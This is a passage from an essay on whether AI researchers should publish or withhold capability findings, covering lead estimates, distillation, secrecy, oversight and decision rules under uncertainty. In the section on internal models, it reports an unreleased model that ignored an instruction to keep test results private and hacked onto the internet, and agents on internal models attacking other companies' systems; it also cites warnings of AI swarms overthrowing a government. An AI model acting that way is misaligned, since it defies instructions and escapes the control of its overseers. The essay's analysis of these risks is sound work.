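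Half of a 16-fold compute lead, measured in time, is equivalent to a 4-fold gain in compute. Epoch AI independently and tentatively guessed that distillation makes training several times more efficient. The two estimates are consistent, though the evidence for both is thin.

The copying has been extensive. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions that Anthropic judged to be attempts at distillation. ChinaTalk puts a later campaign by Alibaba at 151 million interactions. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

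Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that this kind of copying can reproduce a model's capabilities without its safety measures. In terms of the race models, such copying speeds up the follower and may also make it less careful.

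All these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A leader deciding whether to pause needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. The blogger scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* It is harder to estimate because it depends on the follower's future compute and talent. It could be longer than seven months if the leader stops releasing models and gives the follower less to copy.

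### How little of this runs through papers

If Chinese developers gain about seven months by following American work, and distillation accounts for 6.5 of those months, everything else accounts for about two weeks. The ChinaTalk writer's list of everything else includes training data that gets cheaper a few months after the leaders buy it, stolen secrets, conversations at San Francisco parties and posts about promising techniques. Published research would account for only part of the two weeks.

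That subtraction understates how much papers matter. The 13-month figure comes from compute alone, so it holds only if both sides train with about equally good methods, which is true partly because researchers publish. If American companies had a full year of algorithmic progress, worth a 3-fold saving in compute, that no Chinese company could copy or reinvent, their lead would grow by about five months. That is close to the most that a year of complete secrecy could add, and any real policy would add less, because staff move between companies and other researchers find the same things.

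One method adds much less. If only American companies used the compute-saving method, their advantage would rise from 16-fold to 20-fold, which is worth about 30 days. If everyone used it, the advantage would stay at 16-fold and the lead wouldn't change. Epoch AI argues more generally that when one side copies the other's method, the compute gap between them stays the same. A company that learns a rival's method must also start a new training run, and if that takes three months, the rival gets further ahead in the meantime.

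Methods also spread from China to the United States. Kyle Chan, who testified to a US House committee in April 2026, said that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese companies' papers, and he doesn't think distillation fully explains those companies' progress. The best recent example of a widely copied method, Attention Residuals, came from Moonshot. If each country's researchers kept their methods to themselves, American developers would lose access to work like this too, though they would probably lose less than Chinese developers would.

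### What a leader could do with the margin

The argument for withholding is that a careful leader can use its lead to work on safety. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent and safety work during a pause cuts it by 70 percent a year, as in an earlier example. An extra month's pause would lower the risk to about 9.1 percent. A leader that keeps its methods private can also offer to share them with a rival in return for restraint, which it can't do once it has published them.

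Companies near the front find this argument attractive. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and shouldn't make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Anthropic also sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would gain from this policy whether or not it used the lead to make AI safer.

The argument against withholding findings is that secrecy makes rivals assume the worst. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the race for the atomic bomb as an example. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the American government to delay so scientists could do more calculations. The government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb." But Emery-Xu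 and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. Better information about Germany might have kept some people from starting, but it wasn't enough to make the project careful.

Secrecy can also make rivals more hostile, which can cancel the advantage it creates. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 can maintain a safety level of 0.4. If secrecy widens the gap to 0.3 but raises enmity to 1, that level falls to 0.3. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries to build trust, though they don't estimate how much this would help. Publishing one paper on training methods probably does very little for relations between the United States and China, but a general policy of openness may do more. Secrecy also makes it more likely that a single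 company or state will win outright.

Both sides tend to assume that the leader would use any lead it had for safety. In the race models, the leader puts all of its advantage into safety because it only wants to build a working AI and gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. A real company can also use the time to earn money, recruit staff or get further ahead. A developer that keeps a finished model in-house for months may be testing it for dangers, but may also be using it to build the next one.

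Companies have done only a little of this so far. OpenAI's pause in training and Anthropic's training delay each lasted weeks, much less than the six months in Bostrom's example.

A single American company also can't use the country's seven-month lead to slow down. Its American rivals are so close behind that if it stopped for six months, one of them would probably take its place before a Chinese company caught up. To use the lead, American developers would have to slow down together, through an agreement or a law.

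If they did, slowing might shrink the lead less than people expect. The lead depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, so giving up half of America's compute would cut the ratio from 16 to 8 and the lead that comes from compute from 13 months to about ten. The ChinaTalk writer also suggests that if American companies held models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

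By comparison, withholding the compute-saving method can preserve at most a month of lead, and only if a leading company uses the method in secret. A university researcher who shelves her method does not add to any company's lead. A researcher at a leading company can ask how it used the last month of lead it gained. If the company spends a tenth of the month gained on safety, the risk in the example falls from 10 percent to 9.9 percent.

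## What withholding costs science and the public

Science and the public can lose something when researchers withhold a finding, even if every day of slower AI progress is a gain. That loss is c in the condition for withholding, Δt × v + c < 0, where Δt × v is the value of the speed-up. Other researchers would use a published method to build better models, but the value of having those models sooner is already in Δt × v, so c shouldn't include it.

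Defenders of open science can raise six objections to withholding. In four, about checking, oversight, power and academic duty, they accept that speed might be a harm but claim that secrecy is worse. The fifth, about safety research, also affects v, because published work may help alignment keep up. Only the sixth, that speed has no victims, is a reason not to count speed as a harm at all.

### Mistakes that nobody can find

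Without peer review, researchers get less feedback and find it harder to correct their errors, and closed groups risk groupthink. Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings AI companies together with other groups, gives this as a main reason for openness.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the company's internal record of how well its models predict text. Outsiders soon found possible problems, which they could not have raised while the figures were secret. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that some worried OpenAI had not corrected for a change in how its models cut text into tokens, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve was an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample was small. PYMNTS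 reports in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that Microsoft's AI chief said different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable.

Checking a capability finding, though, also speeds up AI. When DeepMind corrected OpenAI's scaling law, developers could reach the same performance with a third of the compute. Someone who thinks faster progress is bad can't count a better training recipe among the losses from secrecy, but they should count the understanding other scientists would have gained and the effort people waste on ideas that a withheld paper would have shown to be wrong.

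An error in an unpublished paper also misleads very few people if nobody uses the method. Checking matters much more for claims that the public relies on, such as a company's claim that its model is safe. Outsiders can do some of that checking without full publication. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz describes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can judge.

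Readers of those reports will have to trust Apollo, because they can't rerun the experiments as they could with an ordinary paper. Mowshowitz also thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. The arrangement is still far better than no outside checking. A researcher with a private method could do something similar by asking two or three colleagues to rerun her experiments in confidence.

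### Whether secrecy weakens those who practise it

In "The Weapon of Openness" (1989), the scientist Arthur Kantrowitz made a broader case against secrecy. He defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions." He accepted that openness also gives information to adversaries, but argued that a society gains more strength from it than it loses.

He argued that people in a secret project can't easily call on outside experts to settle a technical dispute, so they tend to settle it by internal politics and avoid changes of course that would embarrass their superiors. Secrecy also hides waste and self-dealing, which then spread to the organisation's later projects. This damage builds up slowly, because a society that turns to secrecy in an emergency keeps the good habits of open science for a while. He thought this was why the Manhattan Project could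 succeed. He therefore thought secrecy could work in the short term but would fail as a permanent policy.

The British navy's choice of a gun-control system fits Kantrowitz's account. The navy compared the candidates in secret in 1912 and 1913, and the secrecy was a major reason it chose an inferior system, which hurt it at the Battle of Jutland. But Kantrowitz offered few examples and fewer sources, and his critics have good counterexamples. Private companies routinely develop products in secret without collapsing. America's National Security Agency, after decades of secrecy, probably discovered an important method of code-breaking years before academics did. Military contractors have also worked in secret for decades without an obvious decline. The critics accept that secrecy does harm, but they doubt that the harm keeps growing, as it must if Kantrowitz is right that secrecy always fails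 in the end.

Frontier developers keep most of their training methods secret and are still ahead, but this doesn't settle whether secrecy slowly erodes good research habits. They hire people trained in open research and read what others publish, so they may be relying on habits formed elsewhere. They also haven't worked this way long enough for a slow decline to show.

If Kantrowitz is right, secrecy makes AI developers less efficient, which somebody who wants slower capability progress might welcome, but it would also make their safety decisions worse. A company that settles technical disputes by politics will also decide by politics whether a model is safe to use. This is a strong reason to open safety decisions to outsiders, but a much weaker reason to publish a method for saving compute.

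### Progress that the public cannot see

Voters and governments make worse decisions when they don't know how far a technology has advanced. In the 1960 American presidential campaign, many voters believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Secret flights had produced evidence that it wasn't, but the governing party couldn't reveal it. Secrecy can also damage public trust. According to *Security Classification of Information*, unnecessary secrecy about radioactive fallout in the 1950s and 1960s probably did much to destroy Americans' trust in the Atomic Energy Commission.

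In AI, this worry is most pressing for models that companies use but don't release. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) for earlier tests and sensible transparency, because an undeployed model isn't automatically safe. The agents that attacked other companies' systems in July 2026 were running on internal models. In another case that month, an unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and hacked its way onto the internet to post them, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

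In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. The unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones. Voters learned this from a news report that relied on sources close to the companies, which is a poor basis for deciding how to regulate them.

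Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, compared Anthropic's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026 and found the internal ones ahead by about 5 points on average on AECI, an index of capability. He argues that companies should use only publicly released models for their own research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, similarly proposes that no model should help build its successor until the public has had it for 90 days. He argues that a company that doesn't trust its safeguards to hold up against ordinary users has even less reason to trust them when the model is designing its successor.

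Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow unless the law prevents it. Releasing a model takes a lot of work on safeguards, interfaces and legal questions, and it may provoke the public or the government. Revenue from today's models also matters less to a company that expects to reach superintelligence first. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively advises against delaying a model's release out of caution unless development slows down too, since otherwise the delay only widens the gap.

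These are arguments for showing people models, and they apply much less to publishing methods. Patel would even let companies make their released models refuse to do frontier AI research, so that rivals couldn't use them to catch up. The best reply to the oversight objection is therefore that companies should disclose their progress and keep their methods private. Pachocki nearly did this when he disclosed how well OpenAI's models predict a fixed sample of the company's code. Their error, measured as log-perplexity, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. He acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought that shared safety measures were worth it.

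In the same way, the researcher with the compute-saving method could tell a government that she has cut the cost of training by a fifth without explaining how. News that something is possible can speed rivals up, as GPT-3 showed, but a saving of a fifth would surprise nobody. Scaling laws are a harder case. Outsiders also use them to make forecasts, so withholding them would have harmed the public more.

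### How much companies disclose

OpenAI published the sizes of its GPT-3 models and the amount of text it trained them on in 2020, but four years later it kept the method behind o1 secret. Safety disclosure has sometimes lapsed too. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reported in 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and that OpenAI had skipped the usual safety report for GPT-4.1.

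These are individual cases, so they don't show how fast disclosure has fallen across the industry. The record for 2026 is also mixed. Laboratories usually guard figures like Pachocki's as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so OpenAI gave up valuable information by publishing them. Companies seem to have become more secretive about how they train models, but some have begun to say more about how fast they are progressing.

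Data on how people use AI is still largely private. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that the companies hold the logs that would show AI's harms in practice, and that releasing them could expose the companies to lawsuits. It proposes giving researchers access to the data and protecting the companies from liability for sharing it.

### Who gains power from secrecy

Whittlestone and Ovadya are concerned that restriction gives a few rich groups and nations disproportionate control, and this concern has become a political complaint. In *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (Reason, 2026), Matthew Petti blames fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated.

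The objection is strong when a large company withholds a finding. Secrecy is profitable, and any capability finding speeds up AI a little, so a company can always give speed as its reason. Partnership on AI warned of firms that protect their intellectual property under the guise of social responsibility. One test is whether the company keeps using the method itself. If it does, it still gets the speed-up while denying it to its rivals.

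It's less clear how much a university or a poorer country gains from publication. Suppose a company spends $500 million on a training run and a university group spends $50,000. A published method that cuts compute costs by 20% saves the company $100 million and the university group $10,000, but the company can still afford 10,000 times as much compute. Publishing makes the smaller group's research cheaper but doesn't reduce the company's relative advantage.

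Publishing changes the balance of power more when the leading companies already have the method, because only the others then gain from it. The leaders' hundreds of well-paid engineers have probably found it, while a small group in a country without an AI industry may never find it. So the objection about power is strongest for the findings that do least to bring dangerous AI forward. The exception is when a competitor is close behind the leader, because a paper that helps a university also helps that competitor narrow the gap.

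Whittlestone and Ovadya think good institutions could remove much of the danger. If a legitimate process decided what to withhold, laboratories couldn't use the risk of harm as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. But Partnership on AI points out that small organisations may lack the resources for an extensive review, and that reviewers can become gatekeepers.

### Safety research that depends on open work

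Safety researchers build on published capability research. Anthropic's work on induction heads was possible because Google had published the Transformer, and researchers outside the companies need to know how a model works before they can test tools for looking inside it. If frontier developers move to secret designs, outsiders will study models that no longer resemble those at the frontier.

The ratio test gives a rough idea of how much this counts. In the earlier example, publishing did more good than harm if it gave alignment at least ten hours of direct help for each day of general speed-up. The compute-saving method speeds AI up by an expected four days, so it would have to bring alignment forward by at least 40 hours. The method would give some direct help, which the earlier example left out, because alignment researchers who train their own models could use it.

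If these researchers made up about 5 percent of the field and got 10 percent more done for a year before somebody else published the method, they would provide the missing 40 hours. That share is plausible, although capability researchers outside the big companies would also get more done, which raises the amount of help needed. Most outside alignment researchers would probably gain little, because they study models that others have trained.

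The objection to withholding carries weight for a small finding, and more for a design that frontier models already use. Publishing such a design would barely speed up the leading developers, and it would let outside researchers check whether their safety tools still work. Private access is a partial substitute. For example, Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, will place interpretability researchers in the company. But a company chooses its assessors, so private access excludes other people, including students, who might get new ideas from a published paper.

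### Academic freedom and public money

Some people hold openness as a basic value, and no estimate of days saved or lost will change their minds. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought these people might reject on principle any proposal to restrict release. They trace part of the tension to the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for AI. One principle says that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all." Another allows restrictions when misuse of a system endangers public health or safety and is highly likely. Neither makes speeding up AI progress a reason to restrict research. The compute-saving method isn't a case of misuse, and even in the earlier examples that make it look harmful, its chance of causing a catastrophe is about one in several thousand.

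Academic freedom protects a scholar's choice of what to publish, including the choice not to publish, so a professor who withholds her own paper violates nobody's freedom. That changes when an employer, a journal or a government decides for her. The most extreme precedent is the American doctrine that information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", or classified from the moment it exists. Partnership on AI notes that some people suspect this is unconstitutional. A professor who withholds a paper also has to consider her co-authors, such as a doctoral student who needs it to get a job and hasn't agreed to sacrifice a career to slow AI down.

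Public money creates a more definite duty to publish. If taxpayers paid for research on the understanding that everyone could use the results, withholding them breaks a promise. Partnership on AI describes a team that discovers serious risks halfway through a project whose funder requires it to publish everything. The team's best course is to tell the funder and ask for a delay or a partial release, since the funder can weigh the public's interest in the results against the harm they could do to the public. Whittlestone and Ovadya would rather assess risk before the research starts, as medical ethics boards do, but they admit this is hard when a project aims at very general capabilities.

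### A harm without a victim

Unlike a poisoning, a four-day speed-up in AI progress has no victim. The final objection is that a harm nobody can point to shouldn't count against a paper, because otherwise people could suppress almost any paper on AI.

The first half of this argument is weak, because governments limit exhaust fumes although nobody can say which driver made which person ill. Counting only harms to identifiable people would also mean ignoring the benefits of early AI, since nobody can name the patients an earlier cure would save. Anyone who counts those patients has to count the people a catastrophe might kill. Supporters of a slowdown can also say fairly exactly what they fear. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and may succeed.

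Publishing a method that saves only 1 percent of compute would speed AI up by about four hours, using the same growth rates and discounts as for the researcher's method. If each year of speed-up adds two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, those four hours would cause an expected 80,000 deaths. Hardly any paper on training methods could do enough good to outweigh that, so a publisher who believed these figures would have to withhold nearly all of them.

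The arithmetic therefore has no natural limit, so anyone who counts speed as a harm has to add one, for example by considering only findings with a large gain at frontier scale, where the estimate of the speed-up is more than a guess. They can also address speed without withholding findings. Christiano's remedies include transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, so a person can call for both slower AI and more disclosure.

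### Choices between publishing and withholding

How much withholding harms science and the public depends largely on how a researcher does it. Whittlestone and Ovadya distinguish between what she releases, when, and to whom. They point out that researchers already make such choices, since few always publish everything needed to run their systems, and they promote some papers much more than others. Partnership on AI adds several ways to time a release, including setting a fixed date and "evented" release, which means waiting for an event such as another group nearing the same result.

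For the compute-saving method, the main options compare as follows.

| What the researcher does | What others get | Speed-up that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the paper without code | Nearly everything | Most of it, since a capable team can rebuild the method |
| Publishes the size of the gain but not the method | A figure for forecasts that nobody can check | Very little |
| Shows the method only to alignment researchers | Some checking and some help for safety | Depends on leaks |
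| Publishes after six months | Everything, but later | All of it, if the date she worries about is a year or more away |
| Publishes when another group is close | Everything, but perhaps a year later | Close to none |

A method that saves compute helps every training run after the paper comes out, so the six-month delay only matters for capabilities that arrive before then, or so soon afterwards that nobody has time to train a model with the method. This result is surprising because delay is a standard remedy in computer security, where it gives defenders time to fix a flaw.

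Waiting until another group is close to publishing the method is much better, because by then it is about to become public anyway. In practice, though, the researcher has to notice that someone else is close, and she may lose the credit. Partnership on AI observes that researchers have no way to register an insight without publishing it in full. If a trusted body kept dated, sealed copies of papers, she could wait with less risk of losing credit.

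Whittlestone and Ovadya also ask who should make these decisions, and who should run and pay for the process. Biology has specialist organisations that classify dangerous microbes. Computer security has centres that handle reports of flaws, and the person who finds a flaw can usually tell the company that makes the software. A researcher with a faster way to train models has no obvious equivalent, because the companies that could use her warning would also use her method. Partnership on AI has suggested a pool of experts, bound by confidentiality agreements, who could advise on such cases.

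## Choosing when it is unclear whether faster is better or worse

A researcher who has weighed the arguments may still not know whether faster AI progress is good or bad. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how much AI research AI systems do themselves, also leaves the question open. It lists earlier benefits as a gain from acceleration and the arrival of offensive abilities before defences as a danger. The good and bad possibilities would cancel only by coincidence, so it is a mistake to leave speed out of the decision on the grounds that they cancel, as some people do.

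### What an uncertain sign is worth

Suppose that if faster progress is bad, each year of speed-up costs humanity 3 percentage points of its chance of survival, and if it is good, each year is worth 1 point. Both values are invented, though the 1 point is close to the 0.85 that Carlsmith's figures imply for somebody who counts only people now alive. Let b be the researcher's credence that faster is bad, meaning how likely she thinks it is. The expected cost of a year's speed-up, in points, is then

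3 × b − 1 × (1 − b) = 4b − 1.

Speeding up AI progress doesn't change the expected risk of catastrophe when b is 0.25. Someone who has no idea which side is right, and so sets b at 0.5, should expect each year of speed-up to add one percentage point of risk. If b is 0.6, each year adds 1.4 points, so the four days in the dilemma add about 0.015 points, or a 1 in 6,500 chance of catastrophe. By Carlsmith's figures, that is about the same as an average person's risk of dying in an ordinary week.

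The researcher has to weigh this against the harm of withholding the paper. With eight billion people alive, 0.015 percentage points comes to about 1.2 million expected deaths, and few papers on training methods have benefits large enough to outweigh that. But if she puts the chance that faster is worse at 20 percent, withholding the same paper would do as much harm as about 175,000 deaths, not counting any loss to science. She can therefore decide without knowing whether faster is worse, as long as she can tell whether the chance is clearly above or clearly below a quarter.

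The break-even credence of one quarter depends on the two invented values. If the possible loss and the possible gain were both 1 point, the break-even would be one half, and a credence of 60 percent would give an expected loss of only 0.2 points a year. Someone who thinks the future outweighs everyone now alive would put the gain at about 0.1 points, the yearly existential risk unrelated to AI, and with the original loss would break even at about 3 percent. Two researchers who agree on how likely faster progress is to be bad can therefore make opposite decisions because they value the loss and the gain differently.

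Maximising expected value treats both kinds of mistake alike and shows how much better one option is than the other. Its weakness is that the answer can look precise even when the credence behind it is made up. The rule is most trustworthy when it gives the same answer for every credence and pair of values the researcher thinks reasonable.

### Leaving speed out

Many researchers ignore speed when the effect is small and they can't tell whether it is good or bad. They are right to do so when a leading developer already has the method or somebody else is about to publish it, because publishing would then barely speed up progress. When they ignore a real speed-up on the grounds that the unknowns cancel out, they are relying on a claim that the philosopher Hilary Greaves has examined closely.

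Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), starts with somebody who helps an old lady across the road. This slightly changes when other people meet, and so which children they conceive, and one of those children may become a dictator. In fact such effects don't cancel, since the sum of many random steps tends to drift further from zero as the steps accumulate. But they do cancel in expectation, because for every story in which helping the old lady produces a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes that the simple cases can be separated from the others.)

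Complex cluelessness arises when people have real reasons of different kinds on both sides and can't tell how to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. The nets save children, which makes the population larger, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Speeding up AI progress raises the same kind of problem. The argument that alignment lags behind has no equally plausible opposite, and the arguments on the other side concern different things, namely disease, overhang and the need for better models to study. Greaves points out that no sensible principle requires a credence of one half whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

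She tentatively explores the idea that a rational person in this position should have a range of credences instead of one. Suppose the researcher finds any credence from 15 to 60 percent reasonable. The expected harm from a year's speed-up then runs from −0.4 to 1.4 points, and what the researcher may do depends on how she treats the range of credences.

- Under a liberal criterion, an act is permissible unless some alternative does better on every credence in the range, so she may either publish or withhold.
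- Under a restrictive criterion, an act is permissible only if no alternative does better on any credence in the range, so she may do neither, although she has to do one.
- Under a third criterion, which Greaves calls supervaluational, it is indeterminate whether she may publish and indeterminate whether she may withhold.

The liberal criterion gives a better defence of ignoring speed than cancellation does. When the consequences of speed don't settle whether to publish, the researcher may decide on other grounds, such as a promise to a funder or a student who needs the paper to get a job. But this defence works only if her range of credences includes the break-even point. If her credences run from 35 to 70 percent and the break-even point lies outside that range, she expects net harm from speed at every credence in the range. She still has to count that harm, even if she calls the sign unclear.

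### Precaution

A cautious researcher might instead compare the worst mistake she could make with each choice. If she publishes and faster turns out to be worse, the world loses 3 points per year of speed-up. If she withholds and faster turns out to be better, it loses 1. She therefore withholds to avoid the larger loss, however likely she thinks it is that faster is better. This means she doesn't have to estimate that probability, which is the number she finds hardest to estimate. The approach makes sense for mistakes that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from them.

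Under this rule, she would still withhold the finding if she were 95 percent sure that faster is good. She would give up an expected gain of 0.8 points per year of speed-up to guard against a 5 percent chance that faster is bad. The result also depends on how she describes the worst case. If it is human extinction, it could happen under either option, since even after a delay AI might kill everyone, or a disaster that earlier AI would have prevented might do so. *From Cluelessness to Clarity* recommends comparing worst cases as a way out of cluelessness, but the comparison still ends in a tie when applied to pausing or continuing AI.

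Precaution works best when only one option has an unlimited downside. Publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus might start a pandemic, while keeping it secret might slow some vaccine research. With a training method, the two sides disagree about whether publishing or withholding has the worse downside, so a researcher who appeals to precaution has usually already decided that the alignment pessimists are right.

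### Waiting for news

Waiting is attractive because a researcher can still publish a paper later, but she can't take it back once it is out. The value of waiting depends on whether she expects to learn something that would change her decision, so she can estimate it.

A more optimistic researcher might put the chance that faster is bad at 20 percent, which gives publishing now an expected gain of 0.2 points per year of speed-up. She expects better evidence within six months, perhaps from tests of whether AI systems can do useful alignment research. She thinks this evidence has a 20 percent chance of raising her credence to 60 percent and an 80 percent chance of lowering it to 10 percent. If she waits, she will withhold the finding if her credence rises and publish if it falls, when publishing will have an expected gain of 0.6 points. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48 points, more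 than twice as much as publishing now, so she does better to wait even though she favours publication.

A researcher who says she is waiting to decide whether to publish should be able to name the evidence she is waiting for and the date on which she will decide without it. If she expects no such evidence, she is withholding the finding, even if she calls it waiting.

Delay can also do harm, and the people it harms may not be the ones the researcher wants to slow down. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the release of AI models that anyone can download, accounting for both the harm from withholding them and the fact that they can't be recalled. Withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to the same capability. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, and scattered defenders after about 1.43,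 so withholding delays the defenders longer. But release also helps casual criminals who would never have found a substitute, so the longer delay for defenders doesn't by itself make release the better choice. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, and each is best for some values of the inputs.

The same reasoning applies to a training method. Suppose frontier developers would find it after one year on average, and alignment researchers outside the companies after three. If discovery is equally likely at any moment, as Commey assumes, then after one year a given developer has a 37 percent chance of still lacking the method, and a given outside alignment researcher has a 72 percent chance. After two years, the chances are about 14 and 51 percent. Publishing late therefore gives proportionally more help to alignment than publishing at once, and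 if she never publishes, the people who go without the method are mainly those she would most like to help.

Some findings lose value if publication is delayed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes results in optimisation and physics that AI agents produced within weeks, with no scientific input from the team that ran them. The team estimated that a proper review would take months and released the results without waiting for one. It acknowledged the drawbacks, but argued that what the experiment showed about AI agents mattered more than any single result, and that institutions can't adapt to a capability that nobody discusses openly. Like Christiano's case for sharing evaluations, this argument concerns evidence of what AI can do, so it gives little reason to rush to publish a training method.

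### Publishing only what helps alignment more

Some researchers use a ratio test, publishing a finding only if it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. The test is appealing because a researcher can judge her own paper instead of the whole future of AI. But it still partly depends on whether faster progress is better or worse, because its threshold depends on how much risk each year adds and how much early AI is worth. The test is most useful for safety research that might also help capabilities, where the ratio varies a lot between papers. It would rule out publishing almost any ordinary training method.

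The ratio test is also easy to stretch. In *Superintelligence odds and ends III* (2014), Häggström wrote that he thought slower progress was safer in most cases, yet he had worked on projects that aimed at general AI. He defended this by arguing that the ratio mattered more than the speed, and that by joining the field he raised the small share of AI researchers who cared about keeping AI under control. He added that he might be deluding himself. By 2026, in *Full speed ahead*, he called accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and counted Bostrom's paper on timing as an argument for it. His earlier defence may have been correct, but nobody could check it, because it counted his own future influence as a gain for alignment. A researcher who uses the ratio test should count only the paper's own effects.

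### The unilateralist's curse

All of these rules leave the decision to one person, which is a problem when several people hold the same finding. Suppose ten researchers have independently discovered a method, and publishing it would do harm. Each wants what is best for the world, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that publication is good. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, so there is a 65 percent chance that somebody publishes. In general, with N holders who each err with probability p, the chance is

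1 − (1 − p)^N.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this effect after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The effect can occur even if nobody in the group is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Their remedy is for each person who could act to do so only if their estimate of the action's value is far enough above zero. In one of their examples, the true values of possible actions average zero, and people's errors vary as much as those values do. If only one person can act, they should go ahead on any estimate above zero. If two people can act, each should go ahead only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and if four can, only if it is at least one standard deviation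 above.

They also give a case from physics. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it uses up, so a chain reaction was possible. He vowed to tell nobody, and others who knew may have done the same. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which set off the British atomic project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

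The curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block an action. If a research team lets any member veto a paper, and each of ten members has a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting, the team has a 65 percent chance of blocking a paper it should publish. Wrongly blocking a paper is easier to repair than wrongly publishing one, since the team can still publish it the next year.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who hold the same finding defer to existing laws or customs, take a majority vote, or, if they can't communicate, act only if they think a majority would agree. As an example of a new procedure, they cite a large group of American microbiologists who agreed in mid-1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety together. The moratorium lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines. AI researchers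 have no comparable custom for acceleration, and their employers compete with one another, so an agreement like this would be harder to keep.

The result of a vote also depends on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues observe that the people able to act may be those who already thought the project worthwhile, while the doubters never acquired the ability. The people who know a new training method mostly chose to work on capabilities, so a poll of them would lean towards publishing. The researcher should also ask people who work on safety or policy. She can do this without disclosing the method, since they only need to know how much compute it saves.

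### If others will publish anyway

The case for holding back seems weaker once we consider what others would do. If the other nine people who have the finding each have an independent 10 percent chance of publishing it, there is a 61 percent chance that at least one of them will. The researcher's restraint matters only in the remaining 39 percent of cases, and less still if someone is likely to rediscover the finding later.

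If others are likely to publish the finding anyway, publishing it is also less valuable, apart from her credit, her student's career and the chance to explain the method better. When others are almost certain to publish, the decision should depend on those benefits.

In the other 39 percent of cases, nine people with the same method have all decided against publishing it. If they are about as well informed as she is, that is strong evidence that she has misjudged it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes this point with game theory. A sensible holder realises that her decision matters only if everybody else has kept quiet, which makes her more doubtful about publishing. But if everybody reasons like this and keeps quiet, their silence is no longer evidence, and she again has a reason to publish. One solution is for holders who think publication is good to publish only some of the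 time.

Suppose fifteen people hold the same finding, and each is right 75 percent of the time about whether publishing it is good. If they all reason this way, each one who favours publishing should do so with a probability of about 15 percent. The table compares this policy with two simpler ones under the same model.

| What the fifteen holders do | Chance that a harmful paper comes out | Chance that a good paper stays secret |
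|---|---|---|
| Each follows her own judgement | 99% | Close to 0% |
| Each allows for the others' silence, without talking to them | 43% | 18% |
| They take a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

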